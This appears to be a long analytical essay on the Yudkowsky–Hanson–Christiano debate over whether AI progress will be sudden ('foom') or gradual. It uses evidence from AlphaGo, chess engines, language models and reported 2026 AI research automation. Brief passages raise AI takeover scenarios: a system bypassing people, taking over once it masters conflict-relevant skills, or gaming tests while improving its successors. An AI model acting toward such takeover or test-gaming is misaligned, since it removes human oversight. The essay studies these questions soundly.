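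AlphaGo's reputation as a jump comes largely from how many people it surprised. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had thought a win over a top player was about ten years away. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the trend of one dan a year and also got about a decade. But Brundage found that the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go within four years, which was off by only one year. Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing programs, had told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most. Because extrapolations of the same history gave both four years and ten, whether AlphaGo was "a decade ahead of trend" depends a good deal on which extrapolation is used.

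DeepMind had beaten Fan Hui in October 2015 but kept the result secret until January. Two months after the match, a user called Adrian posted the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) on the forecasting site Metaculus. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the odds at 30% before the Fan Hui match and 90% after it, though "before" must mean before the announcement, because the question was posted after the match. A participant in a later online discussion put the earlier figure at about 20%.

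The question covered only 2016, so neither figure implies that forecasters expected a ten-year wait. If the chance had stayed at 30% every year, the probability of a win would have reached about 50% within two years. At 20%, it would have reached that level within three.

Accounts also differ on what chance forecasters gave AlphaGo of beating Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had given it a 20% chance, and that he had agreed with them. Another participant looked up the odds from the day before the match and found 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus. Yudkowsky answered that neither site was limited to superforecasters. On Good Judgment Open's question *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), AlphaGo became the crowd's favourite on 9 February, a month before play began. The final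 figure was 98%, but by then AlphaGo had already won games.

The surprise therefore came mostly with the January announcement, and some of it was due to secrecy. For three months DeepMind had a program that could beat a professional while outsiders were still debating whether anyone would soon build one. This is a small instance of what Yudkowsky feared, even if the program's strength was close to the trend.

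### Chess as a comparison

Chess allows a stricter test because its records are longer. AI Impacts, a research group for which Grace has written, defines a discontinuity as an advance well above what past progress would predict. It measures the size as the number of years the earlier rate of progress would have taken to produce the same gain. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applied this measure to the best program each year on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which has programs play thousands of games on standard hardware. It found no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

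The largest jump, equal to about four years of progress, came in 2008, and its cause is unclear. According to Grace, the association moved to much faster computers just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also rose sharply, so the new program explains part of the jump.

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so it does not appear on the Swedish list. Whether it was a jump has to be judged from its match results instead of the list's smooth record. In the first match it scored 64% against Stockfish, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and in the longer second match its lead was about 50. Grace found that chess programs had gained around 50 points a year over four decades. At that rate, AlphaZero was only one or two years ahead of the best existing program.

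Hardware may explain even AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish. The LessWrong commenter gjm estimated that AlphaZero's extra processing power was worth 240 points, assuming 20 points for each doubling. Grace reports larger gains for the chess programs of her time, 30 to 60 points for each doubling of the number of machines. At that rate, the extra hardware would be worth several hundred points, although returns were probably smaller at Stockfish's level. On either assumption, AlphaZero's lead does not show a jump in the quality of chess algorithms.

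The same method had put DeepMind many years ahead of the trend in Go. In chess, AlphaZero went from random play to passing Stockfish in four hours of training. That was a large jump for one program, but it finished slightly above an engine that already existed. How quickly a system learns matters to the foom debate mainly when no other system has already reached the level where it ends up.

AlphaZero might still have been a jump in a different ability, playing several games with one method. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives this possibility little weight. AI Impacts had not checked the claim, and it doubted that anyone had worked hard on that ability before. One jump among many areas of AI research would also be weak evidence of where to expect another. If AlphaZero turned out to be a substantial jump in something people had been trying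 to improve, AI Impacts would consider jumps near AGI more likely. It had confirmed only about five discontinuities of more than ten years of progress in the history of technology.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Christiano became the main defender of gradual progress a few months after AlphaGo Zero, though he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build AI slightly worse than AGI first. Christiano expected even that AI to be so useful that it would transform the world before AGI arrived.

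Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would include growth nearly seven times as fast as today's, followed by even faster growth. Like Hanson before him, he disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether there would be an intermediate period of growth.

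By December 2026 neither doubling had happened, so the test remains open. It may also fail to measure how smoothly AI ability improves. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep useful AI out of much of the economy, so output would keep growing slowly until an AI became powerful enough to bypass people altogether. In that case the four-year doubling would never come, even if AI ability had improved smoothly.

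The strongest counterexample to Christiano's general rule was humans. Chimpanzee brains are not much worse than human brains by most biological measures, yet chimpanzees have nowhere near a tenth of human technology. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of potential that earlier generations had left unused. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company with excellent products and no sales department. Its sales leap when it hires salespeople, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI companies, by contrast, are looking for any small change that would make their products much more useful.

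Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not been selecting humans for nuclear engineering either. Brains shaped by making hand axes and outwitting other people were general enough to do it. He took this as evidence that some small design changes produce many abilities at once, whatever the designer is aiming for. Christiano's explanation does not require such a change, but it does not rule one out.

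### The 2021 dispute over AlphaGo

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about these questions in a series of online chats in September 2021. Yudkowsky repeatedly said that AlphaGo should have surprised someone with Christiano's views. He argued that very little in it was new to AI research and that it had plenty of technical forerunners, yet they did not form a smooth line on a graph of Go strength.

Christiano first argued that the jump was modest. Programs had reached 4 or 5 dan in 2012, and AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger about four years later, which was close to the earlier rate of progress. He thought its successors had gained about eight more stones, partly from better hardware, and estimated that DeepMind had ended up five or six years ahead of its nearest competition.

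Yudkowsky objected to measuring in stones. A stone might not mean the same thing at every level, and someone looking back could choose whichever scale made progress look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph of the old trend dated from 2014, before anyone knew the outcome. But when he redid the sum in Elo points, the gap grew:

1. The final program was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012.
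2. At 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress.
3. Only five years had passed, so the program was 11 years ahead.
4. Better playing hardware accounted for at least two of those years, and self-play ratings probably exaggerated the rest.

This suggested seven to nine years, but Christiano's overall best guess was ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". Ten years is on the border of a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, although DeepMind built up the lead through several versions of the program rather than in a single advance.

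Christiano conceded that the jump was large, but said Go had improved so much because hardly anyone had invested in it before. He distinguished innovations, which start small and can advance suddenly, from industries, where many people spend heavily and progress is smoother. As a technology becomes important, he argued, it turns from an innovation into an industry, so jumps become rarer just as they begin to matter. He said modern deep learning was already a typical industry, and that the closest case to what Yudkowsky imagined was the atomic bomb, which had taken years and tens of billions of dollars.

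Explanations offered after the fact deserve suspicion, but two pieces of evidence support Christiano's. Grace had recorded in 2013 that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs, so Christiano did not invent the low investment to save his theory. And in chess, where programmers had worked hard for decades, the same DeepMind method gained only a year or two of progress. Yudkowsky had guessed, without much confidence, that a graph of chess strength would jump for the AlphaGo family of programs. AlphaGo was still a bigger jump than Christiano had at first believed, so it should have changed his view somewhat, but it did not refute that view as clearly as Yudkowsky claimed.

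The explanation also limits how reassuring Christiano's view can be, because people can invest heavily in AI in general while almost nobody works on the idea that turns out to matter. Yudkowsky expected the decisive advance to resemble the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the first that could fly at all, rather than a larger version of earlier machines. Christiano asked him for a prediction, other than the end of the world, that would distinguish their views. Yudkowsky struggled to give one because he too expected most measures of progress to rise steadily until the threshold.

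Part of the disagreement was over what to measure. In a discussion that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, Matthew Barnett showed that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well programs predict text. The essayist Gwern answered that no one could have predicted from that trend which new abilities would appear when. An AI's ability could triple every year on some hidden scale, with the step from 5 to 15 producing a minor research paper and the step from 66 to 200 transforming society. Christiano offered to predict gradual progress in whatever people cared about more, such as the money AI earns or the jobs it does. His offer is a fair answer for abilities people already measure, but not for those that have yet to appear.

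### Self-improvement as a threshold or a slope

Christiano accepted that AI would speed up AI research, but he argued that before any AI is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and before that one that helps only slightly. Each would make progress somewhat faster, so growth would accelerate without a sudden break. He granted one exception, that the change would be extremely fast if AI research itself resembled AlphaZero's progress at games.

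Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the million grows to about 22 billion. So a tiny, smooth change in the cause makes an enormous difference to the outcome. He also thought mediocre self-improvement might come only a month, or even an hour, before great self-improvement, since people had gone from poor tools for thought to building AI in an instant by evolutionary standards.

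A chain reaction grows once its multiplication factor passes 1, but its speed also depends on how long each generation lasts. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 693 generations to double. This is sudden in uranium because a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a new generation of AI models takes months. Astral Codex Ten also doubts the comparison, because neutrons are lost and discoveries are not. An AI that improves itself slowly keeps each gain, so there may be no equivalent of a reaction that dies out.

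On this view, the speed depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines Elon Musk with a computer for a brain, which he can study and rewrite. If his first useful change takes a year, the second might take less time because he is now more intelligent, or longer because he has already found the easiest one. Many sciences need a growing number of researchers to keep making discoveries at a constant rate, which suggests that ideas get harder to find. AI Impacts added that feedback loops are common and that very few grow fast enough to dominate the world. It knew of no good reason to expect one in AI to be exceptional, but said that a quantitative model could change that assessment.

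### Measurements of AI doing AI research

By 2026 companies were reporting how much AI contributed to their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI wrote a few percent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic published the second estimate in September and based it on ratings by its own models, which may not be reliable judges.

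AI also seems to be getting better at choosing what to work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but according to the paper, this estimate is probably too high.

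According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, OpenAI also says it uses AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in about six months, though the share must have started at 1% or less to grow that much. GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

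These reports describe the intermediate stage that Christiano predicted. AI was doing a substantial part of AI research at more than one company before any AI could do all of it. Yudkowsky can reply that the stage is passing quickly, since Anthropic's figure rose from almost nothing to a quarter in about half a year.

The gain in speed differs from AI's share of the work. If AI does a fraction *a* of a project's work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. The last column below assumes that a fifth of the original time was spent waiting for experiments, a wait that AI cannot shorten.

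| Share of the work done by AI | Speed-up | Speed-up with waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.8 times |

Without waiting time, steady automation has a modest effect for a long while and then an enormous one, so Christiano's smooth inputs can lead to something close to Yudkowsky's sudden output. Waiting time limits the speed-up to a factor of five. Much of the disagreement about self-improvement is therefore about how much of AI research faster thinking cannot speed up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives one example, the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. In a pilot study it cites, forecasters gave an 18% chance of six years' progress in two, even assuming that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

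Most tests of AI systems do not capture this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that these tests focus on software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as thinking of ideas and choosing among them. It proposes that companies also track how their researchers spend their time and how their research budgets are split between people and machines.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. None of the figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rules out that position.

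*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. But in the example above, even an AI that did all the researchers' work would make progress only five times as fast, unless it also found ways to shorten the experiments.

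## Hanson's reply that general ability needs many parts

Hanson accepted that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive advance, but he objected that Go is a single skill, while a foom requires one system to outdo the rest of the world across nearly everything people do for a living. He made this argument on *Overcoming Bias* in March 2016, after the first AlphaGo, based on how innovations add up across an economy. He made it again on LessWrong in October 2017, after AlphaGo Zero, this time based on how programmers build large software.

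### One firm's product and a nation's range of skills

Hanson's 2016 argument began with ordinary companies. A small team working in secret can greatly improve one product, and sometimes much of the gain comes from a single idea. But he thought such large gains were rare, even within a company. In his view, most value comes from many small improvements that people make through detailed practice, and abstract theory contributes little.

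A nation combines the work of many teams, so one team's breakthrough hardly changes its total output, and nations grow more steadily than firms. Nations also depend more on sharing. A firm may profit from keeping a team secret, but a nation would hurt itself badly by shutting out outside ideas. Hanson saw the same pattern in software. A few people can write a specialised program, but a broad product such as an operating system takes much larger teams. No single innovation makes much difference to the broad product's performance.

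Hanson defined AGI as software with nearly human competence across almost all the mental tasks that matter to an economy. Its scope would therefore be like a nation's, while a Go program's is like that of one firm's product. A large, sudden advance in Go by a small team would not be unusual for software.

Suppose an economy uses 1,000 skills, and each unit of output takes one hour of each. If one skill becomes a hundred times faster, a unit takes 999.01 hours instead of 1,000, so output per hour rises by 0.1%. A plain average of the 1,000 skill levels would rise by 9.9%, but that average gives the same weight to a hundredfold gain at Go as to doubling 99 other skills. The table extends the calculation to larger numbers of skills.

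| Skills that become 100 times faster | Hours for the whole job | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999.01 | 1.001 times |
| 500 | 505 | 2 times |
| 900 | 109 | 9.2 times |
| 990 | 19.9 | 50 times |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 times |

As Hanson said, one skill hardly matters, but speeding up the last 100 skills raises output more than tenfold. A tool that supplied many missing skills at once could therefore produce a very large jump. Hanson described this possibility in 2017, though he did not believe in it.

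His claim that broad abilities improve steadily also depends on an assumption about how skills are related. Suppose the yearly improvement in each skill varies with a standard deviation *σ* of 30 percentage points. For *n* skills, the standard deviation of the average improvement is

*σ* · √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)·*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the improvements in any two skills. If skills improve independently, *ρ* is 0, and the average of 1,000 skills varies by only about 1 point. If *ρ* is 0.25, the average varies by 15 points, and adding more skills hardly reduces this. Nations grow steadily because their industries mostly improve for separate reasons. A learning method that worked in many fields would make *ρ* larger.

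According to Hanson, people who expect a foom must believe that small teams that share little will produce AI innovations far broader and lumpier than those seen in other software, perhaps because AI innovations rest more on mathematics and basic theory. He saw no sign of this and asked for a formal data set of software projects that would show it.

A reader offered a small piece of data from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program that beat the best human players had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. Two changes had added about 80 points each, a few had added 25 to 35, and many had added less. The two largest changes supplied about 40% of the gain, which is lumpier than Hanson's general description suggests, but Arimaa is as narrow a task as Go.

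Another reader asked why one ambitious team could not collect the published solutions to many narrow problems and combine them. Someone answered that other teams could do the same, so the first would not be far ahead. A third reader thought AlphaGo had impressed people because DeepMind needed so little effort to adapt existing methods to a new problem. If that effort kept falling, building a new specialised AI would eventually take no human labour. The reader doubted that a bundle of such programs would be AGI, but the comment exposes a gap in Hanson's argument, because one small team could still build a system that needs thousands of parts if a single method let it make them with little effort.

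### Simple tools in complicated combinations

In October 2017 Hanson argued that researchers had spent decades finding simple tools that apply in many fields and easily beat people, without producing anything close to AGI. Computers can sort lists far better than any person, for example, and linear regression predicts one quantity from others better than people can. Regression itself relies on another general tool, matrix inversion. Hanson called AlphaGo Zero a new tool of this kind, expected more to follow, and doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed for AGI.

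Hanson argued that programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools. In payroll software, for instance, the arithmetic is trivial, and most of the work goes into tax rules, leave, corrections and exceptions. A better way of adding numbers would not improve the software much. Hanson wrote that the main difficulty in such systems is usually managing complexity, and that their architecture matters much less than their detail. He said this was what he had meant in 2008 when he doubted that architecture was the key to AGI. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool.

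That concession makes his position compatible with DeepMind's experiments. Residual layers alone added over 600 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero. At the older rate of about 100 points for each doubling of computing power, this was worth six doublings, or 64 times the hardware. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson proposed building systems with different architectures and different amounts of work on the details, then measuring how much each contributed. If architecture made a difference of 10%, it would deserve attention but would not change the forecast. If it made a difference of 10 or 100 times, someone could find a better architecture and suddenly be that far ahead. Residual layers made a difference of that size in Go. The disagreement is over whether a better design would improve a very broad system as much as it improves a Go program, or only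 as much as it improves payroll software.

Yudkowsky thought the Go result was relevant to broad systems. He told Hanson that excellent performance at a narrow task is "extremely suggestive" when the components look general. Hanson answered that the components might be more general than the task, but they also had to be general compared with everything people can do. He thought only a broad set of skills would be good evidence of that.

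In the interview, Hanson extended the argument from software to intelligence itself. Most of what people learn at school or at work consists of specific tools, and he thought these supply most of the value, while the few very general ones supply relatively little. He suspected that people expect intelligence to be different because they think of a great mathematician such as John von Neumann, who seems to have been better in perhaps five ways rather than 100,000. Hanson preferred to look at competing animals, firms and nations, where success usually comes from many small advantages.

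His example at the other extreme was a cockroach. He thought computers had long ago passed a cockroach's computing power, yet no machine could do everything a cockroach does to survive. He wanted an artificial insect that could live in a complicated environment, real or simulated, with predators and parasites. A program that reproduced only a bee's dance or sense of smell would not satisfy him. This is a high standard for useful AI, which need not copy an animal's whole way of life, but it shows that by breadth Hanson meant handling all the awkward details as well as the central problems.

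### Measuring complexity

A reader of the 2017 post objected that DeepMind had removed complicated parts from its program and it had improved. Yudkowsky had stressed the same simplification. If one general tool can replace several specialised ones, counting the parts in today's systems will overstate how many a future system needs. Hanson replied only that going from *N* general tools to *N* + 1 is weak evidence.

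Another reader described the trend that would support Yudkowsky. Researchers adjust a design by hand until someone finds a way for the system to learn those adjustments itself, then repeat the process with the new design. AI would become steadily more general without becoming more complex. The reader thought it equally possible that AlphaGo Zero came from a single step of this kind, after which progress would again require more parts and special cases.

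Researchers need a measure of complexity to tell these possibilities apart, and Hanson had not given one. A commenter pointed out that an image-recognition network is complex and narrow compared with linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero is complex and narrow compared with a plain image-recognition network. The commenter argued that the word "complex" was useless if Hanson would always say that the missing technique was more complex than DeepMind's latest one.

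Readers proposed measuring complexity by the size of the finished program or by the number of purpose-built modules in it. Both are better than counting connections, which would make a bucket of water, with about 6 × 10²⁶ hydrogen bonds, more complex than a brain. But people may disagree about what a module is. In a later discussion, one participant counted four or five modules in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, by one method and eight or nine by another.

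Learning makes a system's complexity even harder to measure, because a programmer could make any software look simple by calling a general-purpose interpreter "the program" and everything it runs "the training data". One reader concluded that training data must add to a system's complexity, but should add less the simpler and easier to obtain it is. On this view AlphaGo Zero really was simple, because it produced its own data from the rules of Go.

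The human brain raises the same problem. A commenter guessed that the smallest program able to grow into a general intelligence would take up less than a gigabyte, because the human genome holds only about 770 megabytes and also has to specify a body. Humans share 98.8% of it with chimpanzees, and the commenter inferred that the shared part has nothing to do with general intelligence. That inference goes too far, because the shared part contains the instructions for a brain that already sees, remembers and plans. The remaining 9 megabytes or so are only what humans added.

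Hanson gave a reason a brain might also look simpler than it is. In a program of 100,000 lines, 100 lines may account for 90% of the running time. A brain runs all its parts at once, so the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume. A scientist who understood that 90% would understand only a thousandth of the code. The rest would take up little space, but the brain would still need it in rare situations.

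### Whether people need a module for chemistry

A commenter more sympathetic to Yudkowsky argued that evolution never selected humans for theoretical physics, chemistry or computer science, and that people do all three with abilities that evolved for other purposes, not with a separate brain module for each. The commenter therefore did not expect AI to match humans at chemistry long before it matched them at mechanical engineering. General reasoning might need many insights, but once researchers had them, all the abilities would arrive together, perhaps with few useful products before then.

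Hanson compared the brain to a toolbox. People build wardrobes and chests of drawers by combining tools that each do one narrow part of the job, with no dedicated tool for either piece. A brain could likewise do chemistry by combining many specialised parts, none of which is specifically for chemistry. Complex software works this way too, so the lack of a chemistry module does not count against Hanson's view.

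However, the toolbox weakens his comparison with a nation. If every job needs many of the same tools, one missing tool can hold back hundreds of jobs, and adding it can improve them all at once. Shared tools raise *ρ* in the formula above. A mind with many parts could therefore improve abruptly, although any particular tool would be unlikely to cause the jump.

Language models have since contradicted part of each forecast. They became useful long before they could do everything a person can, so the period with few useful products did not occur. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in March 2023, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad only in July 2025. Abilities have also developed unevenly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, became good at mathematics but remained poor at writing. But the same model learned law, chemistry and translation in the same training,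 without developers building a separate program for each.

### Separate services or one system

Before language models could do so many kinds of task, many people expected AI to develop as separate, specialised systems. The engineer Eric Drexler made the most detailed case for this view in his report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposed that companies would provide superhuman ability as separate services, such as interpreting requests, suggesting plans and testing the results. Developing new services would itself be a service, so AI could speed up its own development without any single system improving itself. *Book Review* (2019), a post about the report on the blog Slate Star Codex, pointed out that Google Translate and AlphaGo were different AIs, and that there was no reason to write one program to do both jobs.

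In February 2019, Hanson discussed Drexler's report in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, noting that Drexler's argument was about the lumpiness of tasks, while his own had been about the lumpiness of innovation. He compared fears of one dominant AI to Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Economists who study firm size find that a firm gains by making something itself mainly when the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought Drexler's critics were ignoring this history, along with programmers' long record of underestimating how much structure a large system needs.

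The critics he quoted argued that AI would be an exception. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote that a network that learns a whole task usually ends up outperforming a system of hand-designed stages. Shah expected Drexler's services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected a single system to overtake them later. Google Translate had already moved in this direction when a network trained on the whole task replaced programs that analysed grammar before translating. Another critic predicted that if many services needed similar abilities, it would be more efficient to combine them.

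Hanson replied that even the best learning systems of 2019 had a lot of structure, and that broader ones would need much more. By 2026 the critics had the stronger case. Translation, programming and legal research all depend on understanding text, and developing that ability once takes fewer resources than developing it separately for each. In the economists' terms, the skills turned out to need close coordination. Hanson's comparison with firms was sound, but he concluded from it that systems would be small, when it could also explain large ones.

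### How complex language models are

Hanson wrote in his 2017 post that the best evidence about whether broad systems must be complex is how complex people find them to be. He added that researchers could start with the broadest existing systems, even if these were far below AGI. A commenter called jprwg, who leaned towards Hanson's view, named two findings that would favour Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, or long-run data showing AI becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this kind of evidence would be the most relevant.

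Neuroscience has produced no such consensus, but language models now provide the other kind of evidence. Their basic design is simple. Nearly all are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in June 2017, four months before the AlphaGo Zero article. A transformer repeats the same kind of layer many times, and developers have made it more capable largely by adding layers, data and computing power. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that a better transformer would help with speech, images and text alike, so one improvement can now advance many skills. Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero was not the last tool AI would need, but the transformer, a more important tool, had already been published when he wrote.

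This convergence on one design also complicates the test of architecture that Hanson proposed in 2019, because architecture may matter a great deal and still give no company a lead if almost everyone uses transformers. Hanson had predicted in 2008 that AI designs would converge, just as steam cars and other early alternatives gave way to a standard car design (pp. 339–340).

The trained model is far more complex than the design. GPT-3 contained 175 billion learned numbers, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 450 times the size of the human genome. Many of these numbers may matter only in rare situations, like the seldom-used lines in Hanson's picture of the brain. He could fairly say that the model's ability comes from all this detail. But he had expected people to supply much of it, which is why he admired Cyc, the database of hand-written facts. A commenter on *Yudkowsky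 vs Hanson on FOOM* argued that Hanson's view implied deep learning could not work at all, because every skill would need its own engineering. Language models learn most of the detail through one training procedure, without anyone writing it by hand.

However, the training procedure has become more complicated. Simple rules for scoring answers were enough to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero in mathematics and programming, but DeepSeek had to add several more kinds of training to make R1 useful for general work. This is what one would expect from Hanson's argument that general ability needs many parts.

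The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described an industry-wide version of this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He wrote that laboratories were building many separate skills into their models during an intermediate stage of training, and argued that this would be pointless if the models were close to learning as people do. The practice is only partial evidence for Hanson's view, because the laboratories are teaching many skills to one network instead of connecting many specialised programs.

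Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer, also rely on conventional software to provide their tools, store their notes, and often check their work. Hanson could count every search engine, compiler and database that an agent uses as one of the many parts he expected. But a commenter had already observed in 2017 that anyone with a computer can run a different program for each task, and that a system unable to do this would hardly count as general. The model that chooses among the tools is still what makes the combination general, and people built most of the tools for their own use.

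Agents also became useful more abruptly than a part-by-part account would suggest. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were shaking his profession. One programmer's impression is limited evidence, and an abrupt change does not require a single great insight. If a job needs twenty abilities and an agent has nineteen, a modest improvement in the last one can suddenly make the agent worth using.

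### Yudkowsky's claim that reality went further his way

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. He was unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required to start producing generalizing systems", and by how quickly those systems improved with more computing power. He could now imagine developers scaling a system up to human ability or somewhat beyond without the recursive self-improvement he had once thought necessary. He therefore found it more plausible that AI would stay below superintelligence for a while before any foom.

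Yudkowsky was right about the number of separately designed parts. Hanson expected general ability to require many distinct tools, but a fairly uniform network acquired a wide range of skills. The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a similar conclusion from decades of AI research in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". As Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* summarises it, researchers keep trying to build human expertise into their programs, but general methods that use more computing power keep outperforming those programs. In chess, for example, programs that searched more positions on specialised hardware surpassed those built on expert knowledge.

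Sutton's lesson is much less favourable to Yudkowsky's view that progress comes from a few deep insights. Yudkowsky had estimated in 2008 that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996 (p. 257). Hanson wrote in 2011 that superintelligent machines would owe their breadth mainly to vast mental content and computing resources (p. 497), which is a good description of a large language model. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that anyone who had believed Yudkowsky would have been very surprised by the growth in computing power used for AI after 2012.

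Some commenters on the review partly defended him. One said that people can run a language model on a laptop, so thinking may need little computing power even if training needs a lot. The review's author answered that laptop models were much weaker than the best ones, and that a mind must also be able to learn. Another commenter thought that sending modern research papers back to 2008 would help more than sending modern chips, since researchers could have made good progress with the hardware they had. The papers might well have saved years, but following them would have required training with amounts of data and computing power that almost nobody could then afford.

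Even in 2021, in a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get human-equivalent performance by simply enlarging GPT to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, and training it on 10¹³ samples. So he was claiming that generalising systems needed less design than he had thought, but not that they needed no further ideas.

People also disagree about how many ideas recent progress required. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to hundreds of small improvements, which the review's author took as support for Hanson. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the main differences were more computing power and the engineering needed to use it. The commenter predicted that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new insights. The commenter thought that the first system to reach a new level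 often contains many clumsy workarounds, which later developers remove.

Open models did match a later version, GPT-4o, by the end of 2024, but the commenter gave no rule for counting insights, so the prediction is hard to score. Both accounts may be accurate, since a simple design can include many small refinements. KataGo, for example, owed much of its speed to six modest improvements on DeepMind's basic method. However, a list of refinements does not show how much each one contributed.

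This combination supports neither man's account of how one system might outgrow the rest. The design was simple enough for a small team to understand, as Yudkowsky expected, but a small team in a basement could not have paid for the training. A single company could acquire the content, which was as vast as Hanson expected, without thousands of suppliers.

### Breadth and automated research

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that AGI was probably at least a century away. He based this partly on experts' estimates of progress in their own fields, which he thought more reliable than their general forecasts. That method works poorly when one invention speeds up many fields at once. By December 2026, his estimate looked far too long.

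In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes a newer version of Hanson's argument about breadth. Reed accepts that AI systems are beginning to build their successors, but denies that automating AI research would be enough to produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. A system that tries to improve its successors by raising their test scores could fail to improve their real ability wherever the tests measure it poorly.

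AI research differs from the other skills in Hanson's comparison because it produces more skills, as a commenter pointed out in 2017. The commenter argued that even if each problem *P* needs its own complicated solver, *S*(*P*), a system that could construct *S*(*P*) for any *P* would be general, and thought AlphaGo Zero's method might be able to build such a system. Another reader replied that Go is easy for a computer to simulate, but even simple quantum systems such as atoms are hard to simulate well.

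An automated researcher would therefore progress fastest where it could easily check its results. If it made 900 of the 1,000 skills in the earlier example a hundred times faster and left the other 100 unchanged, output would rise about ninefold rather than a hundredfold. That would still transform the economy, and the system could still take over if it had mastered the skills that matter in a conflict.

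## How much one result should change a forecast

Hanson accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a valuable new tool, but he thought it was hardly evidence for either side. Several readers of his LessWrong post objected that any surprising result must be at least some evidence, and the argument that followed was more about how evidence works than about Go.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A result supports one view over another only to the extent that the first view made it more likely. If two forecasters both gave an 80% chance of rain, a wet day does nothing to show which of them understands the weather better. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

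odds after = odds before × P(result | first view) / P(result | second view)

Statisticians call the fraction on the right the Bayes factor. *The Single Most Prevalent Misinterpretation of Bayes' Rule* warns against treating it as the final answer. A view that gave the data five times the probability its rival did is five times as plausible only if the two started out equally plausible.

Suppose one reader gives Yudkowsky's view a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, and then a result appears that is five times as likely if the view is right as if it is wrong. The first reader's odds should go from 1:99 to 5:99, or 4.8%, and the second's from 1:9 to 5:9, or 36%. The two readers still disagree even though both have responded correctly. For the first reader to reach even odds, the result would have to be 99 times as likely if the view is right.

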